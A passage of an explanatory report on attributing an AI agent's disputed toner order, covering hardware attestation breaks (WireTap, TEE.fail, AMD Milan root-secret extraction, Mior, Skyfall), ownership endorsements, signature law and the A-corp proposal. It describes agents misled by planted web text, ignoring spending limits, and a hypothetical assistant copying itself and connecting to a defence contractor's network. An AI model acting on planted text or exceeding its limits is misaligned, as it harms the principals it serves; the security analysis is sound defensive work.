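In WireTap, researchers had already used a forged report to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain for private contracts. The network sent them the seed from which its machines derive their shared keys.

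### dstack and the borrowed GPU report

The researchers also attacked dstack, Phala's software for running applications inside TDX. They broke the guarantees of two applications built on it, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a web interface for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection. The GPU report was genuine but came from a different computer.

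NVIDIA's report describes a card, and the supplier relies on the virtual machine to confirm that it is using that card. If the TDX report is forged, the virtual machine may not exist, and the GPU report then shows only that some NVIDIA card was in the right mode.

Forged attestation undermines any claim that a particular model acted. A forger can report the hash of an approved model while running a cheaper one, or while a person types the answers. If the owner of the server running TEE_HEE, the social media agent, had extracted the processor's key, they could have written the agent's posts themselves and still supplied its attestation report.

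### Copying a key from a genuine TEE

Besides forging reports, an attacker can steal keys directly from a program's protected memory, without touching the attestation system. Chuang and colleagues took a Secret Network key this way and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network, whose cryptocurrency was worth $57 million.

On AMD's processors, TEE.fail extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, while the library ran inside a confidential virtual machine. The attack worked even though OpenSSL's signing code was written to avoid leaking secrets through its timing. AMD had also added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software, but not from a device attached to the memory wires.

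This means an agent's signature can be misleading even when its attestation report is accurate. The approved model and code may be running as described while someone with a copy of the agent's key signs orders on another machine. Keeping the key inside a TEE was supposed to prevent this.

### Physical attacks are out of scope

Intel responded that it still doesn't promise to prevent physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues cite documents from 2020 to 2022, before the attacks, in which both companies said that their TEEs don't fully protect against physical access.

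In 2018, researchers extracted attestation keys from SGX through software alone, using an attack called Foreshadow that exploited the way processors execute instructions ahead of time. Intel issued microcode updates, and patched machines could obtain new attestation keys. Intel has no comparable fix for WireTap or TEE.fail.

Chuang and colleagues reply that the chip makers' assumptions don't match how people use the chips. Intel and AMD design server TEEs for data centres and rely on the data centre's owner for physical security. But many applications use TEEs to avoid trusting that owner. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine located anywhere, as long as it passes attestation.

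Flashbots, which runs BuilderNet services and designed one of the proposed remedies, explains in *Mind the Gap* why most businesses never noticed the problem. A company that rents a server from Google has a contract with Google and can sue if something goes wrong, so it already has reasons to trust the data centre. The toner supplier has no contract with whoever houses the agent's server. It sees only the attestation report, which is the same whether the machine is in a guarded data centre or a garage.

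The same problem would affect the hardware attestation planned for K-Veritas. Researchers often own the machines that run their experiments, so the people being checked would have the physical access required for these attacks.

### Lists of approved processors

A forger with an extracted key can misreport everything except which processor the key came from. Intel's certificate for that key contains the processor's identifier, and changing the identifier would invalidate Intel's signature. The supplier can therefore keep a list of processors in guarded buildings and reject reports from any others, including reports forged with a key from a server in someone's garage.

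The harder problem is finding someone who knows where each processor is. Google knows this for its own cloud, and its *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains how to extract a processor's identifier from an attestation report and look it up in a public registry of Google's machines.

This is a recent improvement. In June, the review pointed out that nothing in a TDX report from Google's cloud showed that the machine belonged to Google. Google published its startup firmware, so the author could run it on a private machine and get a report that looked just like one from a Google data centre. The author had heard that Google was working on a fix. Flashbots has since added Google's registry check to its verification software.

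### Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement

Intel has proposed a way for any owner to vouch for its machines, called a Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE). Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, define the format in a draft from July 2026. All three work at Intel. Together with Flashbots' description, it works like this:

1. The owner keeps an inventory of the permanent identifiers of the processors it buys.

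2. When a new machine first starts, it generates a second identifier for the whole machine. A document signed by Intel connects this identifier to the processors.

3. The owner, or a company acting for it, signs an endorsement with the machine's identifier, the owner's name, and start and end dates.

4. The supplier checks the attestation report as usual, then confirms that the identifier in it matches the endorsement. It also has to decide whether it trusts the company that signed.

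An owner that sells the machine should reset it to factory settings, which gives it a new identifier and makes the old endorsement useless.

The tools for POE have shipped since the June review reported that they had not. According to *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by the moderator Benny_Intel on Intel's forum, the first release of Intel's generator could only read the identifiers. By July, Bronk and colleagues could point to open-source tools that also create, sign and check endorsements. The endorsement is still separate from the attestation report, so the supplier has to obtain both.

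An endorsement can remain valid after the facts it describes have changed. Intel's generator makes endorsements valid for five years by default, and the draft's example runs from 2 June 2026 to 2 June 2031. The format has no way to revoke a single endorsement. If the owner sold that machine in 2028 and forgot to reset it, the buyer could pass it off as a data-centre machine for another three years. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter validity periods and suggest giving each group of machines its own signing certificate, so that the owner can revoke a group's endorsements all at once.

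### Inspections, security chips and certificates

Owners may be unable or unwilling to sign endorsements. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of organisations that use TEEs, keeps its own registry that matches processors to buildings. zkVerify (2025), a member, says several members check and sign each entry, so no member can change the registry alone. In June 2026, the only verification method in use was manual inspection of the machines, which is slow because people have to verify each processor. The review also reported that the public couldn't yet search the registry.

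*Mind the Gap* also describes Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), the subject of the paper *Proof of Cloud* (2025). DCEA uses a separate security chip, or a software version that the cloud provider manages. The cloud provider certifies the chip, and the virtual machine's report includes a hash of the chip's public key. The supplier compares the startup measurements in the virtual machine's report with those in the chip's report. If the reports come from different machines, the keys or measurements should not match. DCEA can also check the software that hosts the virtual machine, which POE does not cover. It needs more cooperation from the cloud provider than POE does, and Flashbots has built only a prototype on Google Cloud. According to Phala, its dstack now combines TDX on Google Cloud with a software version of such a chip that Google manages.

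*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a simpler method, in which any organisation can issue an ordinary digital certificate for the processors it controls. The supplier then compares the identifier in the certificate with the one in the report. This added about 5 milliseconds to each check, while reading DCEA's security chip took 300 to 550. The method also covers AMD and Arm processors, though Sakurai had to use an emulator for Arm. AMD already offers cloud providers, but apparently not other organisations, a key that marks reports as coming from their machines. Sakurai works for Acompany, which has its own confidential computing laboratory, and is comparing these systems with a rival design of Sakurai's own.

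### Trusting whoever houses the machine

All these schemes depend on an honest and careful organisation. Sakurai acknowledges that TEE Anchor relies on trust in the organisation's physical security. A dishonest data-centre owner could attack its own endorsed machines. As Flashbots points out, it could also hand one to an accomplice without resetting it, and the machine would still pass. A stolen machine would also pass until its endorsement expired or the owner noticed the theft and revoked it.

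Someone could also extract a processor's key before the machine reaches the data centre. An honest owner might then endorse a machine whose key a forger already holds. Sakurai suggests resetting machines when they arrive.

A reader of the June review asked whether its advice was simply to trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The author replied that the attacks matter when an attacker has physical control of the machine, and that a large cloud company prevents this. This is a reasonable answer for most purposes. Google's data centres have armed guards and biometric locks, and installing an interposer there would probably require several people to keep quiet, which is a lot of effort to fake a toner order. But the supplier is then relying on the cloud company's guards and reputation as well as on the processor.

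The earlier invented figures show how much this matters. After the signature check, there was a 10% chance that the operator had made the record. Attestation then reduced this to zero, on the assumption that an operator couldn't forge the report. The table shows what happens if some operators who invent orders can also forge reports:

| Chance that an operator who invented the order could also forge the report | Chance that the operator made the record, after a valid report |
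|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5.9% |
| 100% | 11.1% |

A trustworthy endorsement from a cloud company might justify using one of the first two rows. An operator with its own servers and the necessary skill belongs near the bottom, where the attestation gives the supplier almost no evidence about whether the operator made the record.

The endorsement helps in a dispute only if the signer has no interest in the result. POE and TEE Anchor let an organisation vouch for its own machines, so the agent's operator could both own the server and sign the endorsement. The supplier would then have only the operator's word that it hadn't tampered with the server.

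Endorsements have brought back the gatekeepers that some TEE users hoped to avoid. The WireTap researchers recommended that networks stop admitting unknown parties' machines as trusted. According to the June review, every network that published a response to the attacks either already had other admission controls or added some.

Knowing the machine's location also does not prevent attacks that need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one such attack, which extracts the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

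### Answers for attested hardware in the operator's hands

An operator with physical control of the server may be able to copy the agent's key from memory. The operator could also make a new key and forge an attestation report that links it to the agent. If the server is in somebody else's data centre, the operator normally can't do either, but the data centre's owner might be able to.

The agent's signature still covers the order. But someone who has extracted the processor's key can put any hashes of the weights and scaffolding in the attestation report. An ownership endorsement covers the machine's identifier, the owner's name and the dates, but not the software or the order.

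The operator or a previous owner of the server could produce a false record without help from the chip maker or the agent's developer, and so could anyone who obtained a key that one of them had extracted. A forger could also make a report for an old order, because a challenge proves that a report is fresh only to the party that issued the challenge. An independent time stamp from the day of the order would expose a report made later, but not one forged that day.

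If an outside operator runs the agent, the company can say that the operator forged both the order and the attestation. If the company owns the server, it can blame a dishonest employee or a previous owner. This is the stolen-key defence again, and the attestation report can't refute it, because a forged report can look exactly like a genuine one. The supplier's best reply is an endorsement it obtained at the time of the order from a data centre independent of both the company and the operator.

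## AMD's EPYC Milan: the chip's root key extracted by software

WireTap and TEE.fail require physical access to the server, so a supplier has some reason to trust a machine in a guarded data centre. But in May 2026, Muyan Shen and Yu Qin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences published *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, which describes how they used software alone to extract the root secret behind the attestation reports of AMD's EPYC Milan chips, the first server processors with SEV-SNP. Anyone with this secret can sign a valid report for any software and make it appear to come from a fully updated machine.

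### The permanent key in the first EPYC processors

Each EPYC processor contains a small separate processor, the AMD Secure Processor, which handles attestation. In the first generation, Naples, attestation depended on a key that stayed the same for the chip's life. The chip derived this key from a secret stored in fuses, tiny links that can be blown but not restored.

Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, extracted this key through flaws in the secure processor's firmware. AMD had already fixed the flaws, but the chip still accepted older firmware, so an attacker could reinstall a vulnerable version. Customers could not reliably check which version a machine was running. An attacker could also use a key from one chip to attack customers on other machines, even those without the flaws.

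Buhren and colleagues concluded that no software update could fix Naples, because an update couldn't invalidate a key that somebody had already extracted. They proposed that future chips derive the key from both the chip's secret and the firmware version.

### How the versioned key works

AMD adopted a similar design, the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), for SEV-SNP. Each firmware component has a security version number from 0 to 255, which AMD can raise when it fixes a flaw. The chip hashes its root secret 255 − v times, where v is the version number.

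The chip hashes the secret 245 times for version 10 and 244 times for version 11. Someone who obtains the version 10 result can hash it once more to get the result for version 9. To get the version 11 result, they would have to reverse the hash, which nobody knows how to do. The chip repeats this process for the other components, including the processor's microcode, and turns the final result into a signing key.

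Newer firmware can therefore also sign as an older version. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that this is useful after an update, because AMD needs time to make the new version's certificates available.

The report includes the chip's identifier and the version. To check a report that comes with a toner order, the supplier requests the certificate that matches both from AMD's key server. If attackers can steal the version 10 key and AMD fixes the flaw in version 11, the supplier can refuse any report with a version below 11, which makes the stolen key useless. AMD relied on attestation this way in 2025. After Google researchers found a flaw in its microcode, AMD released updates that let a customer's virtual machine verify that the fix was in place.

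All of this depends on the root secret staying inside the chip. Anyone who has it can calculate the key for every version, including versions AMD hasn't released yet, so raising the minimum version doesn't keep them out.

### Two ways to extract Milan's root secret

Buhren, Krachenfels and colleagues first extracted the secret from Milan using physical access, as described in *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021). They briefly disturbed the processor's supply voltage during startup, which let them run their own code on the secure processor. Their equipment cost about $42. Preparing a Milan chip took less than four hours, and the automated attack then succeeded after an average of 46.5 minutes. An attacker could do this to their own chip and use its key against distant systems.

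Shen and Qin's attack requires control of the server's software and the ability to replace its startup firmware. An administrator can have both without visiting the data centre. Many servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small computer for managing the machine remotely, and Shen and Qin used one to install firmware on their test machine. SEV-SNP is supposed to protect a virtual machine even from someone with this much control.

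The attack has two parts. MilanLaunchy lets the attacker run code on the secure processor while it uses outdated firmware. AMD disclosed the underlying flaw in 2021 and raised the version number, so MilanLaunchy alone yields only keys that a careful supplier would reject. BadFuse then exploits missing write protection on the chip's fuses to recover the root secret. Shen and Qin have published code for the whole attack, so others may need less expertise to repeat it.

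| | 2019 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | Naples | Naples, Rome and Milan | Milan |
| Access needed | Ability to install older firmware | Physical access | Control of the server's software and startup firmware |
| What the researchers extracted | The chip's permanent key | The permanent key and, on Milan, the root secret | The root secret |
| Can a minimum version keep the forger out? | No, the key has no version | No | No |

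### AMD's response

Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on 6 January 2026 and BadFuse on 8 April. On 29 April AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action on BadFuse, because the attack depended on MilanLaunchy, which used a flaw AMD had already disclosed.

AMD's advisory *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (12 May 2026) calls MilanLaunchy a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021, and says the attack isn't possible on Milan firmware from version 1.0.0.3 onwards. The advisory doesn't mention BadFuse or the root secret.

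AMD's answer may reassure an honest owner who runs current firmware and controls who can change it. It doesn't help a supplier in a dispute with the person who runs the server, because that person can reinstall the old firmware. Milan can't prevent this, and the flawed startup code is in read-only memory that AMD can't update. The 2021 fix let suppliers recognise reports from old firmware, but a forger with the root secret can claim any firmware version.

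In August, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) described another problem Shen had reported, which could let an attacker run code on the secure processors of Milan and the two following generations, Genoa and Turin. The attack needs physical access, which AMD considers out of scope, but AMD had released firmware updates. The bulletin doesn't say whether the attack could expose root secrets.

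### What owners and suppliers can still do

Owners can restrict who may change the startup firmware. AMD recommends such controls for its Threadripper PRO 59x5 WX workstation processors, which have the same startup flaw. Shen and Qin also suggest reinstalling official firmware in case somebody planted malicious code before the machine arrived. Neither measure helps once somebody has extracted the secret, because the owner can't replace it.

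The safest choice for an operator is to move the agent to a newer processor. A supplier can encourage this by refusing reports from Milan. AMD uses a different root key for each generation, so someone with only a Milan secret can't forge a Genoa report. But refusing Milan reports would also exclude honest operators with Milan servers, who would need other evidence, such as a sealed log from an independent witness.

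AMD can revoke certificates for particular chips, but only if it learns of the theft. A supplier should still check AMD's revocation list. Cloud providers can sign reports with a separate AMD key that hides the chip's identifier, but according to Shen and Qin, that key's security depends on the versioned key, so using it doesn't avoid the problem.

Future chips could derive the key from a hash of the firmware as well as its version number. In 2021, Buhren and colleagues argued that an attacker's own firmware would then produce a different key, which would be useless for forging reports. But every firmware update would also change the key, even one that fixed no security flaw, and machines could no longer sign as an older version.

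### Forged reports on newer processors

Genoa and Turin have an additional firmware check that blocks MilanLaunchy. But researchers at ETH Zurich have forged attestation reports on these generations without extracting a key.

In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde did this on both generations by controlling the hypervisor, the software that runs a server's virtual machines. The attack takes 1 to 25 milliseconds. According to XCA, the researchers' website, it worked every time and needed no physical access. The researchers reported it to AMD in September 2025.

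Mior, another attack from ETH Zurich, became public in November 2026. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes a test in which a malicious virtual machine produced reports with the hash of a harmless one. The attacker needs to control the hypervisor and startup firmware, and the server must contain a device such as a graphics card. The team tested one Turin chip and thinks Milan and Genoa may also be vulnerable. AMD's firmware fix dates from August, but AMD didn't plan to give server makers the full update until December, so many servers probably don't have it yet.

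Skyfall, announced the same week, lets the hypervisor read secrets from a virtual machine. Researchers from ETH Zurich and Google recovered a disk-encryption key this way, after changing the test machine so it paused at the right moment. A signing key inside an SEV-SNP machine might be exposed the same way.

AMD has a better chance of fixing these newer flaws than the one in Milan. In Mior, the real secure processor signs the false report, so the attacker has to keep using a vulnerable machine. If AMD raises the version number with the fix, suppliers can refuse reports from unpatched machines. An extracted Milan secret works on any computer, and no update to the original server can prevent its use.

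### Administrators outside the building

A registry or endorsement can show that a processor is in a guarded data centre, but not who administers the server. If the toner agent's operator owns a Milan server in someone else's data centre and manages it remotely, the guards and locked doors don't prevent this attack.

An operator that rents only a virtual machine from a large cloud company would find it harder to cheat. It normally doesn't control the hypervisor or the startup firmware, so it would need help from someone at the cloud company or would have to break into the company's systems. The company's own administrators might have the necessary access, and they could use it remotely.

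So the supplier needs to know both where the server was and who had administrative control of it, including under any previous owner. Records from the management controller might show that someone installed old firmware, but whoever administers the server may be able to delete those records.

### Old reports after the break

Suppose the supplier accepted a toner order in March 2026 with a valid report from a Milan server. The attack then became public, and in June the company denied placing the order. AMD's reports contain no date, so somebody who extracted the secret in June could make a report that listed the firmware version in use in March and looked as if it came from then.

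If an independent witness time-stamped the report in March, a forger would have needed the secret by then. That is less likely than a forgery made after Shen and Qin published their code, but it was possible, because the physical attack had been public since 2021 and somebody else might have found the software attack early.

Some invented figures show how much the time stamp could matter. After the signature check in the original example, the odds that the company wanted the order rather than that the operator made it up were 60 to 10, or 6 to 1. Suppose a dishonest operator had a 1% chance of being able to forge a report in March and a 50% chance by June:

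| Evidence | Odds that the company wanted the order |
|---|---|
| No attestation report | 6 to 1 |
| Report first seen in June | 12 to 1 |
| Report time-stamped in March | 600 to 1 |

When researchers break a family of processors, a supplier should keep its old reports but stop treating them as sufficient on their own. It should get any unstamped reports time-stamped as soon as it hears of the break. A stamp from May wouldn't prove that a report dates from March, but it would show that the report wasn't forged in June.

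The supplier should also keep the chip's certificate and AMD's revocation list from the day of the order, and have them stamped with the report. If AMD later revokes the certificate, the report will fail a new check even though it passed in March. The stamped copies would show that the supplier checked properly at the time, which may matter if the contract requires only reasonable care.

Recording in advance which chip the agent runs on also helps because, as with TEE.fail, a forger can't change the identifier of the chip whose secret they hold. This narrows the possible forgers to people who have had access to that chip, or who got the secret from someone who had.

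### Answers for a key attested by a Milan processor

Extracting the chip's root secret doesn't by itself reveal the agent's signing key, and the agent's software can still use that key. But someone with the root secret can make a second key and a valid report that links it to the agent.

The attestation report covers the chip's identifier, the firmware versions, the software loaded at startup and 64 bytes chosen by the virtual machine, which can hold a hash of the agent's public key. It doesn't show whether or when the secure processor signed it.

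Anyone who has had enough control of the server could produce a false record, including a former administrator who extracted the secret years ago. Replacing the agent's key or updating the firmware doesn't take this ability away.

The company can claim that the report was forged, as it could after a physical attack, and the forger may now be someone who had only remote access. It can make this claim even about an order that predates the disclosure. A time stamp from before May 2026 makes the claim less plausible, particularly if the supplier can also show that nobody with a stake in the order had administrative control of the server.

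## Electronic-signature law and two proposals for AI agents

A court would have to decide who pays for the disputed toner order even if nobody ever establishes how it came about. Under most of the laws the court might apply, the main issue is whose act the order was, which can be easier to settle than why the agent placed it.

### Signatures and seals in the EU

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), usually called eIDAS, defines three grades of electronic signature. An ordinary signature can be just a typed name. An advanced signature must identify the signatory, belong to them alone and reveal any later change to the document. It must also be made with a key that the signatory can, with a high level of confidence, use "under his sole ...". A qualified signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. It is an advanced signature made with a certified device, and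 a supervised company called a qualified trust service provider vouches for the signatory's identity.

Only a human being can be a signatory, so neither an AI agent nor a company can sign in its own right. Companies use electronic seals, which are evidence that a document came from them. The conditions for an advanced seal are almost the same as those for an advanced signature, except that the company needs control of the key rather than sole control. The regulation's introductory notes also mention sealing software code and servers, so a seal suits a company's agent better than a signature does.

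eIDAS doesn't mention AI agents, but the wording of the two tests suggests these answers:

| Arrangement | Could it make a person's advanced signature? | Could it make the company's advanced seal? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can read the key | Probably not, because other programs can use or copy it | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| The agent's provider uses one key for all customers | No, the key doesn't identify the customer | No, though it could make the provider's own seal |
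| The key is in the company's hardware and the agent can request signatures | Doubtful, because the agent can sign without the person | Probably, if the company controls the machine |
| A person approves each action with their own key | Probably, if the key is tied to their identity | No, the key belongs to the person |
| An independent witness holds the key | No | No, though it could make the witness's own seal |

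The hardest case is a person who deliberately lets an agent use their key. They could argue that they keep sole control because they decide when the agent runs and can stop it. The European Union already lets a trust service provider hold a signatory's key on a remote server, if its procedures keep the signatory in sole control. But such a server signs when the signatory tells it to, whereas an agent may sign because of text a stranger wrote on a web page, which makes it hard to have a high level of confidence in the person's control. For qualified signatures, only a qualified trust service provider may manage somebody else's key, which rules out most companies that run agents.

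A certified device doesn't solve this problem, because certification covers the hardware and system software that protect the key but not the application that prepares the document for signing.

Courts cannot reject a signature that fails these tests as evidence merely because it is electronic or below the qualified grade. eIDAS leaves contract law to each country, so national law determines whether the company agreed to buy toner, even if the seal is flawless. The EU kept the sole-control test when it amended the regulation in 2024. Osborne Clarke's *eIDAS-Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) shows further changes that the European Commission proposed in November 2025.

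### Electronic agents in US law

US law puts less weight on who controls the key. Every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (1999). UETA applies only if both parties agreed to deal electronically, though according to a file from the Alaska Legislature (2003), the circumstances can show this agreement, which need not be formal.

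Under UETA, an electronic signature is attributed to a person if it was that person's act. Any kind of evidence can show this, including evidence of how well a security procedure works. A valid signature from the agent's key is therefore evidence, but not conclusive proof, that the company placed the order.

UETA also has rules for "electronic agents", programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Two of them can form a contract even if no human knew about it. The official comments treat such a program as a tool of whoever uses it. In their example, a computer reorders goods when stock runs low, and its orders count as its owner's acts. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws foresaw that AI might produce agents that act autonomously and not just automatically, and it left courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

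The rules on errors give less help to a company whose agent misbehaved. A person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program can sometimes cancel the transaction, if the program gave them no chance to correct the mistake and they act promptly. This protects a human customer using a shop's software, but not a company whose own software made the mistake.

Another rule applies if the parties agreed on a procedure for catching errors. The comments describe a buyer who wants 100 items but whose system changes the order to 1,000. If the buyer followed the agreed procedure, and the seller skipped a step that would have revealed the mistake, the buyer can avoid the larger order. A company and its toner supplier could agree that the supplier will confirm any order above $1,000 by phone. If the supplier then ships $4,800 of toner without calling, the company has a good argument for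 not paying. A court might not treat an order caused by planted text as this kind of error, in which case the ordinary law of mistake would apply.

### Unexpected orders

UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It has no legal force until a country enacts it. Under the model law, the parties to a contract can agree in advance how to attribute the actions of an automated system. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and that person can't disown it solely because the result was unexpected.

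If an outside operator runs the toner agent, it may be unclear who "uses" it. The company is probably the user, because the agent buys things on its behalf, but the operator also uses the agent to provide its service. A clause in the supplier's terms could remove the doubt.

The Model Law also bars the supplier from relying on the order if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the company didn't expect it. If the company has ordered about $480 of toner every quarter for three years, an order for ten times as much might put the supplier on notice. The company's case would be much stronger if the planted text was on the supplier's own website.

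Singapore's highest court faced a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on Quoine's platform, and Quoine reversed the trades. The court held that Quoine had broken its contract. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited the other's mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer knew and intended, since the program had no knowledge of its own. But that program always gave the same output for the same input. The person who sets up a language model can't foresee its decisions in that way, so a court would learn less from what that person knew and intended.

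In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave the passenger wrong information about refunds. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned misleading advice rather than a signed order, but it suggests that a company will struggle to treat its agent as a separate party.

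### Who has to prove what

Payment terms can matter as much as the quality of the signature, because the party making a claim normally has to prove it. If the supplier shipped the toner on credit, it has to prove that the company ordered it. If the agent paid at the checkout, the company has to sue to get its money back, and the burden of proof moves to the company.

Two California cases show how much evidence a signature may need. In *Ruiz v Moss Bros. Auto Group* (2014), an employer relied on an electronic signature that the employee didn't remember making. A manager stated that the employee had signed but didn't explain how she knew, and the employer lost. In *Espejo v Southern California Permanente Medical Group* (2016), the employer described the private username and password that the employee needed to sign, and the court accepted the signature. A toner supplier would similarly have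 to explain who could use the agent's key.

In the EU, some of the burden depends on the grade of the signature or seal:

| Evidence | Starting point in court |
|---|---|
| Ordinary or advanced signature | National rules of evidence apply |
| Qualified signature | Same effect as handwriting; national law decides how to challenge it |
| Qualified seal | The court presumes that the data are intact and came from the named company |
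| Qualified time stamp | The court presumes that the date and time are right |

National laws can add to this. Italian law presumes that the owner of a qualified signing device used it, unless the owner proves otherwise. In Germany, someone who denies a qualified signature has to point to facts that raise serious doubt. An agent's owner who says only that a thief might have copied the key would probably fail in both countries. A report of malware on the machine used to sign, in the week of the signature, would be much more useful.

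The presumption for seals covers only origin. If the company's runtime sealed the toner order, the court would start by assuming that the order came from the company, but would not have to assume that anyone there meant to order it.

eIDAS also helps people who suffer a loss because a trust service provider broke the regulation's rules. They normally have to prove that the provider was careless or acted on purpose. If the provider is a qualified one, it has to prove that it wasn't at fault. An AI company that signs its agents' requests doesn't take on this burden merely by holding a key.

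### The toner order in court

Whether the company owes the supplier is a separate issue from who ends up with the loss. The answers below apply the general approach of UETA and ordinary contract law, though details vary by country and state:

| What happened | Does the company owe the supplier? | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The company wanted the order | Yes | The company, which has the toner |
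| Planted text misled the agent | Probably, unless the supplier had reason to suspect a mistake | The company, unless its contract makes the operator pay |
| The agent ignored a limit | Probably, unless the supplier knew about the limit | The company or the operator, depending on their contract |
| A thief used a copied key | Probably not, unless a contract or the company's own conduct makes it responsible | The supplier, or whoever failed to protect the key |
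| The operator made the record | Yes, if the operator had authority to order or the company made it seem so | The operator, if it can pay |

The last column omits the model's developer because a claim against it would be difficult. The developer often has no contract with the company, and its contract with the operator usually limits what it has to pay. New EU product liability rules, which cover products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. But they compensate people for injuries, damaged property and lost data, so they wouldn't help a company that paid for unwanted toner.

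A mandate could change several of these answers, because a supplier that had received one would have known the limits of the agent's authority.

If the law treats the agent as the company's tool, the company owes the supplier the money whether the company wanted the order, planted text misled the agent, or the agent acted against its principal. In the original example, these three explanations had a combined probability of 80% after the signature check. In a civil case, the supplier usually needs only to show that its account is more likely than not, so it could win without anyone finding out whether the agent was misled.

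A signature may therefore be enough to get the supplier paid, even though it doesn't show which of those explanations is correct. The company then has to recover its money from the operator, and the agent's logs, instructions and web pages matter a great deal in that second dispute. A contract can simplify this dispute too, for example by making the operator pay for any order above an agreed limit, whatever the cause.

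US law on business bank transfers goes further because it can assign the loss from an unauthorised transfer even if nobody ever identifies the thief. If a bank and its customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer usually bears the loss. The customer can move the loss back to the bank by proving that the thief didn't get in through the customer's staff or systems. These rules don't cover a toner supplier, but a supplier and its customers could write similar rules into their contracts.

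Such rules are easy to apply, and they encourage people to protect their keys. They can also be harsh, because an owner who took every sensible precaution may still have to pay for a theft they can't explain.

### A legal entity identified by its keys

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes new law for cases where nobody can tell which agent acted. In its example, someone asks an AI assistant to speed up their home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because one agent had connected the house to a defence contractor's network. Some agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to owning the one that approved the connection.

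The example involves two problems. The first is connecting each action to a person who may be responsible. The second is telling AI agents apart by their goals, so that the law can give the right agent a reason to behave. Arbel and colleagues think solving the second is necessary because owners can't watch every decision, and they use agents so that they don't have to.

They would solve both with an "A-corp", a company that AI agents run and human beings own. It works like this:

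1. The owner registers the A-corp, which can hold property, make contracts and appear in court under its own name. The law requires the owner's identity.

2. An AI manager receives the A-corp's secret key. Any action taken with that key is legally the A-corp's own.

3. The manager gives other agents tokens with narrower powers. One might inspect network settings, and another might spend up to $100.

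4. A public registry lists the A-corp's public keys and can list the limits on each one. A supplier checks an order against the registry before accepting it.

Liability therefore depends on which key signed the order, so the supplier doesn't need to know which of 17 copies placed it or whether the operator replaced the model last week. An ordinary company can sometimes argue that an employee had no authority to act, but an A-corp can't argue this about its agents because they have no legal identity of their own.

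Arbel and colleagues also expect the arrangement to influence the agents. Because an agent needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, an A-corp that has to pay for damage gives its AI managers a reason to grant powerful keys only to agents whose goals they share. A-corps that choose badly lose their money and disappear. Over time, each surviving A-corp should behave like a single agent with consistent goals, without anyone having to inspect the models.

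This requires AI systems, conscious or not, to respond to the prospect of losing resources and to care about results that outlast a single task. An agent that runs for ten minutes to restock an office may have no stake in the A-corp's finances next year.

The owners would have limited liability, so they would normally lose only what they had invested. If the toner agent's A-corp had $2,000, the supplier could recover at most that much of its $4,800 from the A-corp. Courts could make the owners pay more if the owners had underfunded the A-corp, mixed its funds with their own or ordered the wrongdoing themselves. A supplier that could check an A-corp's funds in advance might ask for payment before shipping.

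### A stolen key and a misled agent

The proposal does not handle stolen keys well. Arbel and colleagues write that if the secure system shows that the A-corp has acted, "that is the end of the story". Taken literally, this means that a thief with the main key could buy toner, sign contracts and give away the A-corp's money, all with full legal effect. UETA would give the owner a defence, because the thief's order was not the owner's act.

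The only theft in the article is of an employee's laptop, and the company responds by cancelling the laptop's access. That works for a token, since the main key can be used to replace it. It is less clear who could cancel the main key, or whether the A-corp could undo what a thief did before anyone noticed. This problem is realistic, since malware has already copied a signing key from an OpenClaw user's computer.

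There is a case for making the A-corp pay anyway, because it can protect the key and the supplier can't. But the law could place the loss on the A-corp without treating the order as the A-corp's own. The owner could then sue the thief, and an investigator wouldn't mistake the owner for the culprit.

The proposal handles a misled agent better. Limits in the registry would stop a $4,800 order, as a mandate would. A misled order within those limits would bind the A-corp, much as it would probably bind a company today. The loss might persuade the AI manager to issue narrower tokens or choose models that are harder to mislead. But a misled agent may have no sign that anything is wrong, so the threat of a penalty doesn't help it recognise planted text.

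Arbel and colleagues don't expect many people to adopt A-corps voluntarily. Someone hit by an AI-driven car had no chance to check a registry first, and criminals prefer partners who don't ask questions. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require agents to use A-corps for significant actions, and make businesses check an agent's credentials or share its liability. No country has created A-corps, though Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations governed by software.

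They also want the public record of ownership to be transparent, yet compare an agent's credential to a bank card that doesn't reveal the customer's name to the shop. They don't explain what would stop a supplier from looking up the owner in that record.

### China's agent-identity layer

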